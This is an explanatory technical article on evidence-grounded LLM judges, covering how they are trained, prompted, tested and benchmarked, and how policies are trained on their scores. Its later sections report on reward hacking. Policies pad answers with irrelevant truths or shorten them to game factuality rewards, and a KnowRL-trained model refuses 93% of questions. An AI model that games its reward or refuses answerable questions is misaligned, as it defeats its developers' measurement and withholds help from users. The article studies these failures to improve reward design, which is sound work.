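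Four open models answered from these passages, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each answer. The labels covered whether the answer attempted the question, whether the passages fully supported, partly supported, failed to support or contradicted it, and whether it was correct and complete. When the passages contained the answer, the preferred response in a pair was the one that did better on the first of these points where they differed. When the passages lacked the answer, a refusal was preferred to an attempt. All other pairs were ties, and removing them left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

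Franzone and colleagues trained their judges with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. A language model trained this way can serve as a reward model, with the logarithm of an answer's probability as the score. But the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so this score favours short answers. For their legal test, the researchers therefore used the average per token:

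score = (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.5 in a five-token answer and 0.9 in a 50-token answer. The short answer has the higher total log probability (−3.5 versus −5.3), but the long one has the higher average (−0.11 versus −0.69).

Results improved considerably when the researchers added training pairs that balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The best version combined these with general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench and scored up to 25.6 points higher than the model before training. The researchers evaluated models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Although the legal training pairs were mainly about Victorian criminal law, training also raised scores on questions about US housing statutes by 16.2 points. The legal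 test set has only 156 pairs, so small differences between versions mean little.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a separate project with the same name as Franzone and colleagues' benchmark, builds about 39,000 training pairs, 33,000 of them from judicial exam questions. It uses GPT-5.2 to score six responses to each question against an authoritative reference answer. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model which answers are correct, whereas Franzone and colleagues mainly teach it to check answers against retrieved passages. The reference answers will need updating when the law changes.

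Training on supplied text has a corresponding weakness. It mostly teaches faithfulness to that text, so better training of this kind makes a judge more reliable when the evidence is right but also makes it err more consistently when the evidence is wrong. RAG-Reward's criteria require a response to follow the retrieved text over the model's own knowledge when the two conflict. The legal preference rule puts support from the passages before correctness, so if the only relevant passage were the 2020 guide to *Chevron*, answer B would win before correctness was considered.

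### What to put in the judge's prompt

A prompt that only tells the judge to follow the evidence has the same weakness. One that invites the judge to use its own knowledge gives it permission to overrule good evidence. A better arrangement is to have the judge base its verdict on the evidence and report any disagreement separately. For the question about deference, the prompt could contain these parts:

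| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the question | "Assess the answer as of 7 October 2026." |
| Labelled evidence | "E1: law school guide, 2020, describes a rule in force from 1984 to June 2024. E2: Supreme Court opinion, 28 June 2024." The text of each passage follows. |
| Verdicts | "Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not settled. Missing evidence does not contradict a claim." |
| Citations | "For each claim marked as supported or contradicted, give the passage number and quote the words that decide it." |
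| Conflicts | "If the evidence conflicts with what you believe, describe the conflict in a separate field. Do not change the verdict." |

The judge should then mark answer B as contradicted, cite E2 and quote "*Chevron* is overruled." A program can check the quotation against the source and compute the score from the verdicts, so that it treats unsettled claims the same way in every answer. Requiring citations slightly reduced false alarms in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

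The conflict field is the least reliable part. When Shah and colleagues gave four judges a way to report conflicts with an incomplete record, three rarely or never used it. A program can instead look for conflicts by asking the judge the question in a separate call, without evidence. Lee and colleagues used a similar step to get each judge's own answer before they changed the references.

If the judge's own answer differs from the evidence, the program should check whether the evidence dates from after the judge's training ended. Newer evidence may contain news that the judge missed. If the evidence is older, like the 2020 guide, the judge may know about a later change, so the program should search for one before accepting the verdict. No published work seems to have tested this arrangement. It needs an extra call for each question, but the program can reuse the result for every answer to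 that question. It will miss cases where the evidence and the judge's knowledge are both out of date, because the two will agree.

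## Testing the judge before relying on it

A wrong verdict looks the same whether the search missed the right page, the summary left out a date, or the judge misread good evidence, so developers can't tell from the system's overall accuracy which step to repair. They can find out by running the same judge on the same answers several times, changing only the evidence.

### Six runs on the same answers

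For each answer in the test, a person first finds the source that settles it. The judge then assesses every answer six times, with the same model, prompt and settings:

| What the judge receives | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Chance | What the judge can do from its own knowledge |
| The right source | No evidence | The most that good evidence can add |
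| The pages that the search returned | The right source | The loss from searching and screening |
| A summary of those pages | The full pages | The loss from condensing, or the gain from less clutter |
| A plausible wrong document | No evidence | The harm from irrelevant evidence |
| A stale document | The current source | Whether the judge notices that evidence no longer applies |

Suppose that a judge's balanced accuracy is 0.62 with no evidence, 0.88 with the right source, 0.74 with the retrieved pages and 0.71 with a summary of those pages. The right source could add 0.26, but the full system, which uses the summary, gains only 0.09. Searching and screening lose 0.14 and summarising loses 0.03, so a better summariser would barely help. Even with the right source, the judge falls 0.12 short of a perfect score, either because it misreads the source or because some test labels are wrong.

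The developer can then add the right source to the retrieved pages and test the judge again. If the score rises to nearly 0.88, the search had missed that source. If it stays near 0.74, the other pages are distracting the judge or contradicting the source.

The wrong and stale documents need their own scoring rule because neither can settle the claim. For the question about deference to agencies, the stale document could be the 2020 guide to *Chevron*, and the wrong one could be a Supreme Court opinion on a different part of administrative law. With either document, "not settled" is an acceptable verdict on answer B, which applies the old rule. The judge fails if it marks answer B as supported because of the guide, or answer A as contradicted because the unrelated opinion does not mention *Loper Bright*.

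Small differences between runs may be due to chance. If a judge catches a share c of n₁ faulty answers and passes a share p of n₂ correct ones, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

½ × √( c(1 − c) / n₁ + p(1 − p) / n₂ )

With 100 answers of each kind and both shares at 0.8, the standard error is about 0.028, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.055 either way. The 0.03 loss from condensing would be well within that margin. Because each run uses the same answers, counting the verdicts that changed is a more sensitive test. If the summary turned 20 right verdicts wrong and 10 wrong ones right, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the developer should test more answers before concluding that the summary made the judge worse.

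### What the test set needs

A judge that flags every answer catches every fault, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of faulty answers. Kumar and colleagues' blind judge, for example, flagged most of the news-summary sentences it was given, faulty or not. A test should therefore also include correct answers, including some that a careless judge is likely to reject, such as true claims about obscure people, carefully hedged answers, and refusals where the evidence is insufficient.

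The easiest way to get matched answers is to take a correct one and plant a single error in it, as Findeis and colleagues did with their LongFact pairs. The two versions have the same length and style, and the developer knows where the error is. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include real mistakes from the model the judge will assess. For evidence that goes out of date, it helps to ask the judge about the same answer at different dates, as Shah and colleagues did with internet standards.

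A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and an answer contains 20 correct claims and one planted error. Even if the judge never notices planted errors, the chance that it flags at least one of the correct claims is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A judge could appear to catch 64% of the faulty answers without finding a single fault. The test should therefore count a catch only when the judge's stated reason matches the known error, a rule that Shah and colleagues also applied. If the judge has to quote the words it objects to, a program can check whether they overlap with the planted error. The test should record correct verdicts with wrong reasons separately, because the same reasoning may produce a wrong verdict on the next answer.

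### Why most of a good judge's complaints can be wrong

Test sets often contain equal numbers of faulty and correct answers, while in ordinary use most answers may be correct. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty:

| | Judge complains | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 80% of the faulty answers and passes 90% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85. But only 80 of the 170 answers it flags are faulty, or 47%. Its passes are much more reliable, since 810 of the 830 answers it passes are correct, or about 98%.

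If c is the share of faulty answers that the judge catches, a the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags, and f the share of answers that are faulty, then

share of complaints that are right = c × f / (c × f + a × (1 − f))

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.1, as in the example, the result depends heavily on f:

| Share of answers that are faulty | Complaints that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
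| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

In practice, the share of claims that are incorrect can be low. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, puts it at 4.5% for the company's best model at the time and 12.9% for GPT-4o. A judge with the error rates above would be right in 27% of its complaints about the better model's claims and 54% of those about GPT-4o's. As models improve, a judge has to raise fewer false alarms to keep its complaints as reliable as before.

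Having a second judge check the 170 flagged answers can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 64 faulty answers and 9 correct ones, so 88% of the answers flagged by both would be faulty. The second judge would miss 16 faulty answers that the first had caught. But two judges that read the same misleading page will tend to make the same mistake, so the second should run its own search.

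### What benchmarks of judges with evidence show

Published benchmarks can help a developer choose a judge before building a test of their own. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, tested 45 reward models and LLM judges on 1,485 pairs of answers. They took questions from 18 datasets, retrieved documents with six search methods, including Google, and had 24 language models write answers from those documents. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the benchmark covers four situations specific to retrieval:

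- **Reasoning across documents.** The better answer combines several documents without a logical error.
- **Precise citation.** The better answer cites what supports each sentence, without missing or surplus citations.
- **Declining to answer.** The documents do not contain the answer, so admitting this is better than inventing one.
- **Conflicting documents.** GPT-4o wrote false documents for this part, and the better answer keeps to the truth.

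For four of the judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer. The overall score also includes the two general parts.

| Judge | Reasoning | Citation | Declining | Conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 77.1 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 76.5 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Self-taught Evaluator 70B | 69.0 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 72.3 |
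| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |

Skywork-Critic had the best overall score, but it chose the answer with worse citations in almost a third of those pairs. Overall scores also hid serious weaknesses. The reward model Athene 8B scored 65.1% overall but preferred the safer answer in only 23.2% of the general harmlessness pairs.

These judges are old, and newer ones may do better. None of the models that Coman and colleagues tested on the benchmark in 2025 scored above 78.3%. Four commercial models rated each answer to produce the labels, and Jin and colleagues kept only pairs on which the four models' scores were consistent. The ratings correlated with human ones at 0.84 on average but only 0.74 for reasoning, so some of the judges' apparent errors on reasoning may be errors in the labels. Still, reward models that scored well on the benchmark also tended to pick better answers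 in best-of-n sampling on retrieval tasks.

ContextualJudgeBench, which Coman and colleagues used to test their reward models, also showed that a judge without special training may prefer an answer that attempts the question even when the text does not contain the answer. A developer's own test should therefore report results on unanswerable questions separately.

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, gave judges a harder task. It tested 14 judges on the work of research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report. The researchers took records of real agents at work and had a language model insert one fault into each. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the intended fault and the original did not. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered records, with 140 faults in the agents' reasoning, 132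 in their use of tools and 200 in the final reports.

The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, so random scoring would succeed less than 50% of the time. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning, presumably because it gave most pairs the same score. When each version received one score for the whole record or report, the best results were 45.7% for reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), and 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3% for reasoning, 53.0% for tool use and 35.0% for reports.

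The judges were best at spotting obvious slips. GPT-5.4 noticed when an agent had picked the wrong tool in 10 of 11 pairs. But it noticed only 20 of 54 faults where a claim had no support in the source it cited, or in any source the agent had retrieved, and no judge noticed more than 28. On reports with invented facts, bad citations or conclusions without evidence, the best judge succeeded 51.8% of the time. The judges were scoring the final report, so they may have had little to check its citations against.

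Judging smaller pieces helped considerably. The next table shows the percentage of successes when the judges used a rubric:

| Judge | Reasoning, whole record | Reasoning, one step | Whole report | Part of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

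A single error can have little effect on the score of a long report but noticeably lowers the score of its own paragraph. Some of the gain from judging paragraphs separately may also come from showing the judge the altered part, which isn't possible when the location of the error is unknown. Judging the whole report was better at detecting faults that depend on context, such as drifting off the subject. A developer could use both methods, checking evidence paragraph by paragraph and scoring the whole report separately.

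Without the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on parts of reports fell from 56.9% to 23.2%. Rubrics had mixed effects when the judges assessed the agents' reasoning, and sometimes made weaker judges worse. All the judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven faulty versions.

Stronger models have come out since Wang and colleagues ran these tests in the first half of 2026, so current judges may score higher. But the benchmark supplies the documents, so it doesn't test how well a developer's own search works. Its false documents may also be a poor substitute for outdated ones.

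### Graders with web access at OpenAI

Some developers use grounded judges to measure how often their models make factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looks for major and minor errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

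Whether 75% is good depends on how many claims each side flagged, because that determines the chance agreement in Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the people and the grader each flagged half of the claims, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5. If each flagged 20%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.22. OpenAI doesn't report what share each flagged. The sample probably had a higher share of doubtful claims than ordinary traffic. The grader flagged only 4.5% of claims from GPT-5's thinking model, and if people flagged even fewer, the two could not disagree on a quarter of them.

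This check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so people never assessed any false statements the grader skipped. A more complete check would have people list the errors in whole answers before they see the grader's list.

OpenAI used a different procedure for questions from LongFact and FActScore. Its o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each as true, false or unsure. The 75% figure applies to the grader for ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't directly measure the reliability of this second procedure.

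OpenAI used a grader with web access again for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and acknowledges in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that the models that detected errors can themselves be wrong. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it used conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. A developer who tests a judge should likewise report results for both claims and whole answers.

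OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test that measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the error that the user reported. The second measure gives the grader a specific statement to look for, much like a planted error, although users may sometimes report a true statement as an error. The card's section on factual errors gives no new figure for agreement between the grader and people, and the 2025 figure is weak evidence about the later graders because they may use different models and prompts.

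### When the judge disagrees with human labels

OpenAI does not specify whether the people who checked its grader searched the web. This matters because a person who doesn't search must rely on memory, as a blind judge does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and labellers who rely on memory notice only 50 of them. A perfect judge would flag all 100, so it would agree with the labels on 95% of the claims, and half of its flags would look wrong. A blind judge that missed the same 50 claims as the labellers would agree with them 100% of the time, so a developer who chose between the two judges by agreement would pick the worse one.

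Even people who compare two answers side by side can miss factual errors, as the annotators of Findeis and colleagues' LongFact pairs did. A disagreement can have several causes, and each needs a different response:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The labeller accepted a plausible but false date | Correct the label and keep the source |
| The judge is wrong | It relied on a page about another person with the same name | Find the step that failed |
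| The facts changed | The label dates from when *Chevron* was still good law | Give the question a date |
| The tasks differed | The labeller checked faithfulness to a document and the judge checked truth | Align the instructions and label again |
| The evidence is insufficient | The labeller assumed the claim was true and the judge marked it false | Allow "not settled" as a verdict |

To find out why the judge and the labeller disagree, a third person should search for evidence without knowing which verdict came from the judge. This person should also check some claims on which the two agreed. A review of disagreements alone can only raise the judge's estimated accuracy, because it may clear the judge of apparent errors but will miss any errors the labeller shared. The GPT-5 card's account of disagreements has this limitation.

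It also helps to know how often people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares LLM judges with people by correlation and kappa, and counts a judge as humanlike if its agreement is within one standard deviation of the human level. This standard is sensible when the people had the evidence, but if they worked from memory, a grounded judge could fall below the human range because it found errors they all missed.

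### What to record for each verdict

None of these checks is possible later if the system stores only a score. For a claim in answer B, that federal courts must defer to agencies, a useful record would contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and date of the question | "Federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute", 7 October 2026 |
| Queries | "is Chevron deference still good law", with the search engine and the time of the search |
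| Pages | Saved copies and addresses of the *Loper Bright* opinion and the 2020 guide, including any page that the program rejected and why |
| Dates | When each page appeared and the period to which its content applies |
| Summary | The exact text that the judge received, with the model and prompt that produced it |
| Verdict and citation | Contradicted, with the quotation "*Chevron* is overruled" and its place in the opinion |
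| Judge version | The exact model version, prompt, settings and scoring rule |

Saved copies of the pages a judge has read let a developer rerun a single step on the original material, even if the pages have since changed or disappeared. If a new judge gives a different verdict on the same saved evidence, the change came from the judge. When the old judge gives a different verdict after a fresh search, the new evidence is probably the cause, although some judges also vary from run to run.

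The judge's version is easy to overlook, especially when a commercial provider updates a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its new safety results, partly because its graders and datasets change. A developer who replaces the judge should run both versions on the same stored test before comparing new scores with old ones.

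## Training a model on the judge's scores

During training, the policy keeps writing new answers and shifts towards those the judge scores well, whereas in a test the judge scores a fixed set of answers. A weakness in the judge that affected one answer in a hundred during the test may therefore affect most answers by the end of a training run.

### From scores to a new policy

Developers usually train the policy to earn as much reward as possible without drifting far from the starting model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability for the starting model. Training aims to maximise the average, over questions and the policy's own answers, of

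r(x, y, E) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The second term penalizes drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β = 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005, which is tiny compared with a reward of 1.

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question with one another. The policy writes the answers, the judge scores them, and a program computes an advantage for each:

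Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the words of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This happens often with an all-or-nothing reward. For example, if 5% of a policy's answers pass, the chance that none of eight passes is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

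### A reward for answers without contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from October 2025, applies this method with a reward called Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. The researchers trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, in five steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** GPT-4.1 picked prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, if the recorded reply contained checkable facts.
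2. **Save web pages.** Before training, a program searched Google with each recorded reply and cached up to ten pages. It dropped prompts with fewer than three.
3. **Write answers.** The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt.
4. **Retrieve passages.** For each answer, the program picked eight passages of 512 tokens from the cached pages. It used BM25, an established formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.
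5. **Check for contradictions.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, read the prompt, the answer and the passages in one pass, and only an answer without contradictions earned the reward of 1. Leaving something out did not count as an error.

Caching keeps the search engine out of the training loop, and judging each answer in a single pass saves more time. Binary RAR processed answers two to four times as fast as a reward based on VeriScore, which checks each claim separately.

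The table compares Qwen3-8B after training with each of three rewards. Claims in long answers count as wrong if the retrieved evidence does not support them. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model.

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
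| Blind judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR beat VeriScore by only about three points on long answers. Its advantages were larger on short answers and in general quality. Training with VeriScore lowered general quality so much that the researchers stopped that run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. VeriScore did less damage to the smaller Qwen3-4B, lowering its AlpacaEval win rate from 41.7% to 38.4%.

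Training on the blind judge's scores made long answers slightly less accurate, but missing evidence may not be the only reason. The judge's prompt was to rate overall quality, while the Binary RAR prompt was to check for factual errors. When the researchers corrected an error in a sample answer, the blind judge's rating rose by just 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. A fairer comparison would be to train a policy on the scores of a blind judge that looks only for factual errors.

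The biographies improved because the policy left out an average of about 16 wrong claims from each one. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. More than a third of the remaining claims were still wrong.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model answered "I don't know" 55% of the time. It was right on 40.2% of the questions it attempted, up from 22.3% before training. When the prompt did not allow it to decline, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before, so training had not made it less able to answer.

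The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check the claims in long answers, so the improvement does not depend only on the judgment of the model that gave the rewards. The two models could still share some weaknesses.

### Ways to raise the score without improving

With VeriScore as the reward, the policy was scored on the share of its claims that were supported. It learned to replace informative details with general statements that are almost certain to be true, and to add true statements that had little to do with the question. On the question about deference to agencies, it would earn credit for saying "Courts and agencies both play a role in interpreting statutes" or for stating the number of Supreme Court justices, though neither answers the question.

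Changing the formula did not necessarily help. A version of VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5 still lowered general quality. Giving credit for every uncontradicted claim, instead of every supported claim, led to accurate but less relevant answers. When Qwen3-32B rated each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing it, the policy learned to write in styles that this judge scored higher.

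*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper, tries to prevent this by adding terms for detail and relevance. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call its method FactGRPO and give the reward as

r = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J

Here T is the number of claims, S is the number with support, and J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference response. The published code sets a to 0 and b to 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1. If an answer has 20 claims and 10 have support, its first term is 10/21, or 0.48. Adding 20 obvious but irrelevant truths raises that term to 30/41, or 0.73.

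In a rerun by Amatya and colleagues, a model trained with only the first term was asked to write a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and listed some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance.

This case shows that the formula rewards padding, but not that training made padding more common. With the relevance term restored, the trained model's biographies contained an average of 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On more varied prompts, the trained model averaged 4.4 and the untrained model 4.0. The rerun was much shorter than the original training, so the model may not have had time to learn to exploit the formula.

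Binary RAR has a different weakness. It favors answers with fewer claims, because they have fewer chances to contain an error. If each claim is true 90% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims passes 12% of the time and one with five claims passes 59% of the time. The policy can therefore raise its average reward nearly fivefold by making five claims instead of 20, without learning any facts.

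The drift penalty limits this only up to a point. In theory, the best policy for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y, E) / β )

If training ran long enough with a β as small as 0.001 or 0.003, failing answers would almost disappear, while passing answers would keep their original proportions to one another. Short answers pass more often, so they would make up a larger share of the remaining answers. Training stops well before this point, so β mostly controls how far the policy drifts in the available time.

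In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The paper does not name the model in this experiment, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, whose main run used 0.003. The main run of Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval win rate, so 0.001 is strong enough for at least some models.

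The reward can also encourage too many refusals. Under Binary RAR, an attempt with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 1. An attempt therefore never has a higher expected reward than a refusal, and only the policy's tendency to stay close to the starting model keeps it answering. KnowRL, another training method, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt then earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which is more than a refusal earns only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

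Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusals rose from 10% to 93% of all questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. If a developer has reference answers, a simple alternative is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for a refusal. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model's probability of being correct is greater than c.

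### When a blind judge's feedback makes answers worse

A judge can mislead a policy even when the policy is not being trained. Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise its answers after reading a judge's reports. In one part of the experiment, the task had specific constraints, and a program counted how many each answer met.

| Feedback given to the model | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 84% |
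| Reports from a blind judge | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| A correct list of the constraints it had missed | 90% |

The blind judge had not seen the task, and its reports made the answers worse by more than a perfect report improved them. Each further round of revision made the answers worse still. Not seeing the task is an extreme case, but the harm was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, as might happen if a developer puts the constraints in a system prompt that the judge does not receive.

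On factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the source, which is closer to ordinary use. The revised answers were again less accurate than the first drafts. On arithmetic, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues did not train a model on these reports. A mistaken report could do more lasting damage in training than in the revision of a single answer, because a bad reward changes how the model answers later questions.

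### What one bad page does to training

A grounded judge can also train the policy to give wrong answers if its evidence is out of date. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the question about deference. Two correctly state that federal courts no longer have to defer, and six state that they must. If the judge gives the two correct answers a 1 and the other six a 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73.

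Now suppose the cached pages include both the *Loper Bright* opinion and the 2020 guide to *Chevron*. The program retrieves passages for each answer separately, and for one of the correct answers it finds only passages from the guide. The answer contradicts those passages, so the judge gives it 0. In a worse case, the guide is the only cached page, so the judge passes all six wrong answers and fails both correct ones.

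| Evidence the judge receives | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion, for all eight answers | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Only the guide, for the first correct answer | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Only the guide, for all eight answers | −1.73 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

In the middle row, a single bad retrieval changes every advantage in the group. Training discourages one correct answer and reinforces the other more strongly than before, along with any quirks of its wording. It also discourages the wrong answers less strongly. Giving the judge the same passages for all eight answers would prevent this, but it would not help in the last row, where the policy learns the old rule.

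Errors like these are worse than random noise because they recur. Suppose a judge reverses its verdicts at random with probability e. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 − e and a wrong one earns e, so the correct answer's lead is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With e = 0.1, the lead is 0.8 instead of 1. The policy learns more slowly but still moves in the right direction on every question, because the errors tend to cancel out over many answers.

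Suppose another judge is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the other 10%, because its pages for them are stale. It is also right 90% of the time overall, so both judges have the same accuracy on an ordinary test. But on the questions with stale pages, a correct answer's lead is −1, and writing more answers only reinforces the error. Binary RAR's training went through its prompts up to four times, so the policy could write as many as 32 answers to one question, all checked against the same saved pages.

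Bad pages can also share a theme. If many of them are old legal guides, the policy might learn to prefer older rules even on questions outside the training set. This is a conjecture, since the calculation above shows only how the rewards would change.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to give less weight to unreliable verdicts. Their method checks each factual statement in the policy's reasoning twice, once with the evidence and once without the most relevant sentence. If Δ is the change in the checker's score, on a scale from −1 to 1, the weight of the verdict is

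w = 1 / (1 + exp( −(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2 ))

A verdict that barely changes probably did not depend on the evidence, so it gets a low weight. The method also applies each verdict only to the words that express the statement, so one mistake in a mostly accurate passage does not lower the score of the rest.

With this weighting, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 25.4% on four tests of factual accuracy, a small gain over the 24.4% it averaged when every verdict had full weight. The method can detect when the checker ignores its evidence, but not when the evidence is wrong or out of date. If the 2020 guide changes the checker's score by 0.9, the verdict still gets a weight of about 0.98 because it depends heavily on the evidence.

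### Counting words instead of reading pages

Checking every statement with a language model is slow. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this check with a count. Its program, CorVer, finds the subject and object of each sentence and looks up how often they appear near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The sentence loses 0.2 if the pair never appears together and 0.1 if it appears one to four times. It gains 0.1 if the pair appears at least 20 times, and its score doesn't change for counts from 5 to 19. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer matches an accepted one.

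The count is a rough guide to whether a sentence is correct. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24% of those whose subject and object never appeared together were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object appeared together at least 20 times. Training with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes across Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the next most accurate method took about ten hours. CorVer also averaged 35.5% accuracy on five sets of questions, compared with 32.0% for that method. The untrained models averaged 30.5%, but some of the gain over them probably comes from the reward for correct final answers.

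CorVer ignores the relation between subject and object, so it cannot distinguish being born in a city from dying there. It also favours facts that many articles repeat. A false sentence saying that courts must still defer to agencies could receive the bonus because courts and agencies often appear together in articles about *Chevron*, while a sentence about a new decision would receive a penalty until someone updated the copy of Wikipedia. CorVer takes little compute to add to a check against current documents, but it is a poor replacement for that check.

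### Which gains survive a fair comparison

Most of these results come from the teams that designed the methods, and each team chose its own models and tests. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reran five published methods, not including Binary RAR. Two of the five, FLAME and FactAlign, train on answers collected and scored in advance. The other three, FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH, use reinforcement learning, and the rewards in KnowRL and FAITH are designed for short questions with known answers.

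The published results did not fully reproduce for any of the five methods. FLAME made biographies more accurate, but it reduced general quality by more than its paper reported. The published FactAlign model beat the model it was trained from, but a new version trained without part of the original data did not.

The original FactGRPO paper reported that the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. In the rerun, it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. The rerun does not refute the original result, because it used only about 11% of the training steps and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

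Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods to compare them directly. In the table, F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims, after irrelevant claims are removed.

| Method | Supported claims per biography | Share of claims supported | F1, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
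| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

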